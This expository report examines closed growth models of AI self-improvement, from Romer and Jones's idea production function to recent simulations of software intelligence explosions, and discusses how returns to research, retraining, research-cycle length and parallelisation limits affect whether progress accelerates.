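# Models of AI capability growth that leave out the economy

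## Growth theory and AI models that leave the economy out

Several recent forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a single feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI systems, the improved systems do more of it, and progress may speed up as a result. The small models behind these forecasts consist of an equation for the rate at which AI software improves, plus a stock of computer chips and a human staff that either stay constant or follow a projection the modeller supplies. They leave out sales, wages, savings and births. In this report, a closed model is one in which AI progress depends only on AI's own level and on inputs that stay fixed or come from outside the model.

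Most closed models are about software because its improvements can be put to use sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If this software feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress while human staff and compute (the computing hardware in use) stay fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

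Discussions of this possibility tend to conflate three questions: whether progress accelerates, how fast and how far it goes, and what it does to the economy. A closed model can be used to answer the first two, but not the third without further assumptions, because it has no variables for output, wages or interest rates. This omission is a little odd, because economists wrote the central equation to explain why incomes rise. In their models, sustained growth required a growing human population.

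The idea of the loop came from outside economics. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inference, modelled the idea in 1985. Kendiukhov summarises the model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). It tracked an effective community of computer scientists, part human and part machine, whose growth depended on the money spent on AI and on computing power per dollar, which rose exponentially. In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec built another simple model, in which growth looks roughly exponential at first and reaches infinity at a finite date, though he thought the assumptions behind that result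 too optimistic. Anders Sandberg later surveyed this computer-science literature. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, that this literature allowed more varied equations than the recent papers, which mostly start from growth economics.

### Three accounts of economic growth

The usual starting point is Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). In Solow's model, capital (machines, buildings) and labour produce output. People save a constant fraction of output, which becomes new capital. The labour force grows at a constant rate n, which Solow took as given. Each extra unit of capital per worker adds less output than the last, while a larger stock per worker takes more saving to maintain as the workforce grows. In the standard case, capital per worker settles at a constant level,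 where saving is just enough to equip new workers. Output then grows at n, so output per head stops rising. Economists call a path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate a balanced growth path.

To account for the long-run rise in incomes, Solow multiplied the production function by a factor A(t), the level of technology, which increases over time and depends on nothing else. This is called exogenous growth because the ultimate source of rising income lies outside the model. The Stanford economist Charles Jones recalls, in *Paul Romer* (2019), that in the early 1980s the conventional view, also taught in graduate courses, was still that nothing in the rest of the economy could influence productivity growth.

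Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) brought research into the growth model. Its argument starts from the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles output with no further design work. If the firm had also doubled its engineering to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling all its inputs would have tripled the storage it produced. Income per head can therefore grow as the total stock of ideas grows, because everyone can use the whole stock.

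For the stock of ideas itself Romer wrote

dA/dt = δ H A,

where H is the amount of human capital at work in research and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a constant research workforce keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate for ever. The reasoning is that researchers build on everything before them. An engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on a hundred years of intervening discoveries. Romer was frank about how much work the equation does. Because the rate of discovery rises in strict proportion to A, unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. Whether research opportunities would eventually peter out was an empirical matter that theory could not resolve, and he saw no sign of it in recent history.

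The evidence turned out to be awkward. In Romer's equation a doubling of the research workforce doubles the growth rate, a prediction economists call a scale effect. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, and productivity growth had not picked up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the scale effect was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified model. Its core is the idea production function from which many of the AI models now start:

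dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, reflects duplication, since researchers who work at the same time repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling their number raises the rate of discovery by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. With β = 0.5, doubling A lets the same team add about 41% more ideas a year, because earlier ideas help them find new ones. But since the stock has doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by about 29%. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ = 1 and β = 0.

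The role of population follows in two lines. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ L^λ A^(−β). For that to stay constant while A rises, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and ideas grow at rate g, this requires λn = βg, and so

g = (λ/β) n.

If L stops growing, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With β = 0.5, A eventually increases roughly as the square of elapsed time. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derived the same result for λ = 1 and concluded that exponential growth in income per head cannot last without population growth. In a later paper, Jones explained that income per person depends on the number of researchers, so income growth depends on growth in that number, which in the long run cannot exceed population growth. Economists call this account semi-endogenous because growth comes from research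 inside the model, while its long-run pace depends on a population growth rate set outside it. Moving more people into research makes a society permanently richer but speeds up growth only temporarily.

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others did not accept the dependence on population. They built models in which a larger population brings a proportionally larger number of products. The number of researchers per product then stays the same, each product improves as in Romer's equation, and income per head can grow exponentially even if the population is constant. Jones objected in his 1998 review that this requires two coincidences: the number of products has to rise exactly in proportion to the number of people, and β has to be exactly zero. He also conceded that only empirical estimates could settle which model best describes long-run growth.

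AI modellers who borrow from economics mostly use Jones's version. It is the cautious choice because research progress in it slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. If a model built on it still shows acceleration, that result doesn't depend on a generous assumption about how easily research produces new ideas.

### Putting AI in the researcher's place

In Jones's model, the research workforce grows slowly, for reasons unrelated to A. Over a longer stretch of history, the two may have been connected. Ord cites Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that for most of the past million years, population grew faster the larger it was. Kremer reproduced this pattern with a model in which population and technology accelerate together. Automated research would create a similar connection, with copies of software in place of people.

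Let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute yields, and let C be the compute available for research. Suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. The effective research workforce is then

L = C·A.

A computing cluster that can run 100,000 AI researchers can run 200,000 once efficiency has doubled, with no new chips. Efficiency is an idea in Romer's sense, so an improvement applies to every chip at once. Putting this workforce into Jones's equation gives

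dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, δ C^λ is a constant, so the rate of progress depends on A alone. The substitution has removed the population, which was the equation's last link to the rest of the economy.

The equation assumes full automation. If some of the work still requires people, the loop is weaker than the equation implies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

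Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse such loops using elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else the same. In the equation above, a 1% rise in A changes the rate of discovery by (1−β)% through its direct effect on further research and by another λ% through the larger workforce. Progress accelerates if these add up to more than 1%, which happens when λ is greater than β.

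The same information is easier to interpret as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's economy, as the formula for g shows, ideas grow r times as fast as the number of researchers. In the closed model, the number of researchers grows exactly as fast as A, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Growth therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

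The equation has an exact solution. Choose units so that A = 1 at the start, and let g₀ be the growth rate at that moment. Then dA/dt = g₀ A^(1+λ−β), and for λ different from β integration gives

A^(β−λ) = 1 + (β−λ) g₀ t.

When r is below 1, β is larger than λ and the right-hand side rises linearly with time. Efficiency grows without limit, as a power of time, but its percentage growth rate declines. When r = 1, the solution is an exponential, A = e^(g₀t), with a constant growth rate. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1/((λ−β) g₀). The left-hand side is then a negative power of A, which can reach zero only if A is infinite, so A goes to infinity as t approaches that date. This is called singular growth.

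(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The letter p avoids the clash, and p > 1 is the same condition as r > 1.)

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the equation's prediction of infinity; the usual view is that some conceptual or practical limit takes over before the predicted date, though the equation may still fit well across a very large range of efficiency until then. Chan and colleagues attach a similar condition to their account of r, in which growth in research labour outruns diminishing returns only while r stays above 1. Published estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1. The prediction of infinity also depends on the choice of equation. If research comes in discrete cycles, each with a minimum length, progress can accelerate without becoming infinite at any finite date.

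The algebra does not support Good's "unquestionably." His argument establishes that a loop exists, since better machines can design better machines, but not that λ exceeds β. Cunningham and colleagues argue directly against Good that full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, or if some other input limits the loop.

The model also leaves out intelligence in Good's sense, since A measures how much work the chips do. Ord therefore describes the model as an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, in which the number of workers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI workforce could also work on making its successors cleverer, and would presumably do so where that was more productive. That seems right for the size of the effect, but the model still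 doesn't describe how intelligence itself grows.

### A worked example

Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, so that g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.10. This is slightly faster than the rate from one simple historical measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If λ is 0.6 and compute stays fixed, β values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 give r values of 1.2, 1 and 0.8.

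| Years after the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3 | 55-fold | 27-fold | 15-fold |
| 5 | 2,900-fold | 243-fold | 55-fold |
| 8 | 1.5 billion-fold | 6,561-fold | 270-fold |

With r = 1.2, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 9.1 years. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, so it doubles each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The first such rise takes about 4.6 years, the second 2.3 years, and the third 1.1 years. Because the intervals keep halving, infinitely many of them fit into 9.1 years.

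With r = 0.8, growth slows from the first day, and by the sixth year the growth rate has fallen to half its original value. But efficiency still nearly doubles during the fifth year, and by the end of that year it has risen about 55-fold, so the chips that ran one AI researcher at the start can run 55. A hundredfold expansion takes about six years on this path, whereas Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The condition r > 1 determines only whether progress accelerates, so a loop that "fizzles out", in the language of this literature, can still produce an enormous amount of growth before and while it does so.

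The value of r also does not determine the initial growth rate, g₀. Doubling g₀ halves the time efficiency takes to reach any given level. If the arrival of automated researchers doubled g₀ in the r = 0.8 case, efficiency would rise about 660-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold under steady tripling, even though the growth rate would be falling the whole time. Over a few years, a one-off jump in speed can matter more than whether r is above or below the threshold.

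After a year, the three paths in the top row of the table stand at 3.2, 3 and 2.8, probably too close for any existing measure of software efficiency to tell apart. By the fifth year, the outer two differ by a factor of more than fifty. An observer would have to wait until well into the process to tell from the data alone which path AI was on.

### Where the compute comes from

The worked example keeps compute constant. Modellers have treated it, and the other inputs to research, in three ways.

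Some models fix the inputs. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), another Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the moment when an AI developer can hand over all its research to AI. From then on they hold compute constant, which they describe as a conservative assumption. Research effort in their model combines cognitive labour with compute for experiments, as labour^α × compute^(1−α). Because labour grows in step with software while compute stays fixed, the returns to research effort fall from λ/β to λα/β. In the example above, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, acceleration would then require α to be greater than about 0.83. Davidson and Houlden also put a ceiling on software efficiency. They subtract a constant from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling and a run that begins by accelerating ends by slowing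 down.

Other modellers choose a growth path for the inputs in advance. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts by feeding projections of compute and human labour into a model of automated research. Solomonoff's model, which has computing power per dollar rising exponentially, is an early model of a similar kind. If compute grows at a constant rate and r is below 1, the equation has a balanced growth path on which efficiency grows r/(1−r) times as fast as compute, or four times as fast when r = 0.8. So a loop too weak to accelerate by itself still multiplies the growth in compute that the modeller has assumed, and a good part of the forecast may come from that assumption. Such a model cannot determine whether anyone could pay for the chips or build the power stations to run them.

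A third group of models treats the inputs as products of the modelled economy, as economists ordinarily treat capital. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from the same semi-endogenous theory as the closed models and assumes that AI can substitute flexibly for human labour. Society can then add labour by reinvesting output, much as it builds more machines. Combined with the increasing returns that ideas already give, this generally makes the economy grow explosively. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop to their own model in which higher output pays for more compute and data. Models that return AI's earnings to AI research as inputs are no longer closed. In these models compute rises with A, which increases the exponent on A and can push a system past the threshold when software alone would not.

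Kendiukhov states the limits of his closed model more openly than most, saying that it describes the dynamics of AI without the economic means of production, demographic parameters or relationships between sectors. Later models leave out the same things. Without output and investment, a model has no revenue to buy chips, and no rising cost or disappointing return that might stop a company from buying them. Without population, it has no human researchers whose scarcity could delay the work, and it loses the one force that sustained growth in Jones's original theory. A model of a single sector omits chip design, manufacturing, energy and the other sciences, all of which take time and some of which AI might speed up.

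Kendiukhov defends leaving out the economy by arguing that a level of AI development close to infinity would transform every other variable, whatever the exact links between them. This argument works for a path like the one with r = 1.2, if r stays there long enough. It is much weaker for the path with r = 0.8, or for any path that reaches a ceiling. Growth on those paths is large but finite, and its effect on the economy depends on the links the model omits.

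Solow opened his 1956 article by writing that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend sensitively on it, and asked that crucial assumptions at least be reasonably realistic. By that standard, leaving out the economy is harmless if adding it back would not change which side of the threshold r falls on or how much growth follows. The example suggests that this standard is hard to meet. At λ = 0.6, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 turns a singularity into a slowdown, and an omitted input could easily have an effect of that size.

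## What the models predict, and how far the prediction depends on the equation

If a modest change in β can turn an explosion into a slowdown, a forecast that uses a single value of β is unreliable. Davidson and Houlden therefore run their model many times, drawing its parameters at random from ranges they consider plausible, and count how often progress becomes very fast. If the ranges are poorly chosen, the resulting probabilities will be unreliable too.

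### Three years of progress in one

The simulation starts when an AI developer replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This immediately raises cognitive labour for research 900-fold, while compute stays constant. The outcome depends mainly on three parameters.

One is the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress outpaces its recent rate as soon as these systems are at work. Davidson and Houlden let it range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated the effect of the same 900-fold increase, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. If software has supplied half of recent progress, that implies about 10 for software alone. The model's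 research equation, with λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, gives 15. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because the penalty for duplication applies to extra researchers but not to faster ones. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems might already have made the easier improvements.

The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median comes from historical data after several adjustments. In about 60% of draws, r starts above 1.

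The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative of the three. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 computational operations, and in the simulation, training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would then be a gain of four factors of ten, give or take two. Davidson and Houlden estimate that another four to ten are possible beyond human efficiency, by adding up guesses about better data, longer training and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor as one year of progress. The largest past gain they cite is a factor of 100 in three years.

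The simulation then advances one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, which is 0.97 times at the median values. r declines as the simulation runs, reaching zero at the limit.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
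|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the progress that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. For scale, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT were three years apart. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously.

The first of these numbers, 57%, depends mostly on the estimate of the initial one-off speed-up, and much less on the feedback loop. Software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to advance at an average of six times its recent pace. Given the range for the initial speed-up, 60% of draws already start above six, so the model would give about 57% even if the pace never changed after the first day. In the median run, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit.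 By then the loop has raised the pace by only 10 to 30%, depending on how one converts that distance into doublings. The more extreme forecasts, which cover four months, depend mostly on the loop, and therefore on r. Three years of progress in four months requires software to advance at 18 times its recent pace. About a fifth of draws start that fast, but 41% achieve that much progress. Ten years of progress in four months requires 60 times the recent pace. No draw starts that fast, but 12% still achieve it.

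Chan and colleagues do a simpler calculation that uses only the loop, without the jump. They start from estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with wide margins of error. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the current pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

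Chan and colleagues state that this result assumes r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. The result also depends heavily on λ, because the timing follows from λ − β, not from the ratio r. A λ of 1.40 exceeds the usual bound of 1 and implies that additional researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed would arrive after about three years. The original calculation gives a moderate answer because it stops at the ninth doubling, shortly before the equation breaks down. The infinitely many doublings that remain in that series would take only about two more months in total.

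In a newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also holds compute and human staff fixed and finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of random draws. In this model too, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date, so either property can define an explosion. The models' agreement on this point is weak evidence that AI would behave this way, because they share Jones's equation. Almost all work on automated research uses that equation, according to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

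### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord tests how much depends on that form by letting the rate of progress be any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A).

A small climb from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If f stays positive and this integral converges (has a finite value), then A reaches infinity at the finite date t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For a power law, f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges whenever p is greater than 1. The percentage growth rate rises under the same condition, so acceleration and singularity coincide in the models above.

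Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. It outgrows them because its growth rate, log A, rises without limit. It stays finite because the integral of 1/(A log A), which gives the time needed to reach a given A, is log(log A). This also rises without limit, so A would take infinitely long to reach infinity. To find the path, let u = log A. Then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2.7, A reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10^23 after four.

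Equations of this kind cover only a narrow range, since A(log A)^1.01 already produces a singularity. Ord can imagine AI research falling within that range if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily move it outside the range, and he would consider the possibility a minor point if improvements fed back instantly.

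### The length of a research cycle

In a differential equation, they do. In practice a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can speed up the next round of research. Ord calls the duration of one such round the generation time. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in continuous time. If A instead grows in rounds that each last one unit of time, it is only 2 at t = 1, and the next four rounds bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have passed and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any f, however steep, if the rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum.

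A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before a finite date. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and A_n eventually exceeds every bound. Durations of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1, but durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

A becomes infinite in finite time only if the rounds have a finite total duration and A grows without bound over them. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at every point in time because the total duration is infinite. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and only adds 1/n to A, A goes to infinity after about 100 units of time. Whether A becomes infinite in finite time therefore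 depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one increases A.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit in a model where each gain in research ability speeds up research only after a delay τ. A reproduction number R compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains amplify. Extra research effort makes them grow faster, but their growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a delay of three months, a small extra gain can at most double every three months, however much research the developer pays for.

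### Retraining from scratch

Training a leading AI system takes about three months, which is hard to reconcile with software that doubles every 11 days. If each round of improvement needs a new training run, each round takes at least as long as the run. Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) and replies that developers can use part of their gains to shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better system in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

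Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, five to speed up the research and one to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling of software would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest scenarios the most.

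This argument assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, when research is about ten times as fast as today and the first training run is still long. The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity in that model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
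|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here, and Davidson concludes that it is unlikely to last less than ten months if the first training run takes 100 days. When Davidson and Houlden later put the milder six-for-five adjustment into their simulation, no probability in their table changed by more than about two percentage points. The milder adjustment applies only if automation comes gradually enough for developers to shorten training in advance.

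Developers may also avoid some retraining by improving a system after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go. Even on Davidson's account, training runs can be shortened only so far, since research a hundred times as fast would require cutting a 100-day run to a single day. His reply holds for a substantial acceleration but not for a singularity, which would need training times to keep falling towards zero.

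Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop can do that. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the methods for the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such quick loops to run out of improvements if the model inside stays the same.

He assumes a minimum length for each round and a ceiling on A, and sketches a path with four phases. In the first, people do the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, so the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. In the third, the rounds are as short as they can be, and A grows exponentially again, now at machine speed, provided each round still multiplies A by the same factor. In the fourth,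 A levels off near its ceiling. An equation with r above 1 might fit the second phase very well and still predict the later phases badly.

### Limits to parallel research

Closed models also assume that research can make use of any number of workers. In these models, doubling the workforce raises the rate of discovery by the same percentage whether it grows from one researcher to two or from one billion to two billion, so enough researchers could achieve any speed. The economist Phil Trammell, of the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity would not double in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined its staff, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

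AI research has similar constraints. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of education, which may bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But copies tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

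He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. The ceiling rises as people and AI systems develop better tools for dividing and coordinating work. In a simplified version that fits the earlier equation, the workforce grows in proportion to A and the ceiling in proportion to A^θ. If θ is at least 1, the ceiling grows at least as fast as the workforce and nothing changes. If θ is below 1, the workforce eventually reaches the ceiling, A^θ replaces A in the formula for labour, and the returns to research effort fall from r to θr. Progress then continues to accelerate only if θ is greater than 1/r, which is 0.83 for r = 1.2. If θ equals 1/r, progress settles at a constant exponential growth rate, possibly much faster than before automation.

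Nobody has measured anything like θ for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Until then, a historical estimate of r above 1 no longer establishes that an explosion would happen on fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1 still rules it out. Trammell still expects that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to how confidently people forecast its timing.

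### What the data can show

More data on A alone would not settle whether growth is singular. The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range, beyond which f may flatten or steepen. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, though someone used to power laws would expect a singularity. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring AI developers to report their generation times.

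Burtsev adds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A large budget can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

The answer can also depend on the units. A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so if a program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right. Measures of AI progress have the same ambiguity, and modellers have to choose how to resolve it. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, but they halve this to three because more efficient training also yields more capable systems. They convert the extra capability into an equivalent number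 of additional copies.

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm. The growth rate of e^(0.05t²) rises steadily, while the growth rate of its logarithm, 0.05t², falls. Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, depends less on this choice, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same moment.

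Even this fails when one measure is bounded and the other is not. The average number of steps a system completes between errors is 100 at one error in a hundred steps, 1,000 at one in a thousand, and infinite if errors cease. Over the same period, the share of correct steps rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord sees a similar problem in the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes with 50% probability. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests. The system might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less compute.

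Tadepalli partly avoids this difficulty by converting time horizons into the share of AI research tasks that a system can perform, which cannot exceed 100%. The conversion requires assuming how the lengths of research tasks are distributed, including tasks much longer than any in the tests. Software efficiency has the opposite weakness. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could keep accelerating even if AI capabilities did not, for example if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

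### A speed-up without a singularity

None of these objections rules out a period of very fast progress. Ord points out that if automation made everything happen ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

A fixed generation time does not prevent this either. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, three years of progress amount to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A developer limited to one round every three months could achieve that in one year if each round brought a 5.6-fold gain. With monthly rounds, each round would need a 1.8-fold gain, which currently takes three months.

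Limits to parallel research threaten the prediction more directly, because much of the initial speed-up comes from adding researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the thirtyfold increase in researchers accounts for a factor of 2.8. If the extra copies contributed nothing, the factor of 5.5 from faster thinking would remain, and a year at that pace would produce about 2.7 years of progress with no new chips. That figure depends on faster thinking being able to make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

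## The case for leaving the economy out

Suppose a laboratory has just handed all its research over to AI. It keeps its chips and the electricity to run them, but from then on it buys no more chips, hires nobody, sells nothing and raises no money. Whenever its AI systems find a better algorithm, they run it on the same chips. Does progress inside the laboratory speed up?

Automated AI research would at least start with a large workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading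 companies employ. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

Progress in a model can speed up even when the research budget is fixed. *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around February 2020, describes a small program in which a civilisation completes research projects, each a random list of tasks. Finishing a project makes some tasks faster and opens up others. One setting fixes the research budget by keeping exactly 100 projects under way. The programmer expected this to slow progress a lot, but the simulation still tended to produce singularities. In the comments, the programmer concluded that "it's quite possible to get an intelligence explosion even without economic feedback loops," and found this odd. Past growth is usually explained by an economic loop, in which better technology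 supports more people and more funding for science.

The remark was a reply to Sammy Martin, who had pointed out that the simulated curves looked almost identical to the record of world GDP. If both observations are right, loops with and without an economy can produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from the shape of past growth which loop caused it. The simulation is weak evidence about AI because the programmer had compared only a handful of runs and worried that the results depended on hastily chosen probability distributions.

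Real AI companies interact with the rest of the economy, which a closed model leaves out. Anyone who applies a closed model to them therefore needs a reason to think that including the economy would not change the answer much, or that the answer is useful anyway.

### Software changes faster than hardware

The most common reason for leaving the economy out is that hardware and the economy respond much more slowly than software. If an explosion would be over in months, nothing outside the laboratory would have time to respond, and a modeller can treat compute as constant. Tadepalli argues in a footnote that compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the short timescales that worry people. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out economic loops when they fit their model to data, partly for simplicity and partly because those loops are slower.

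The software loop is faster than the loops for chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in all three. For software, the main delay is the three-month training run. For chip technology, manufacturers have to fit each improvement into their factories and then make a new stock of chips, which takes many months. For chip production, someone has to build the factories, which takes years.

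AI will probably automate software research first, then chip research, and then the chip factories. Software research happens entirely on computers, and the companies that want to automate it can study their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and testing a new idea often requires a physical experiment. Automating the factories would take advanced robots.

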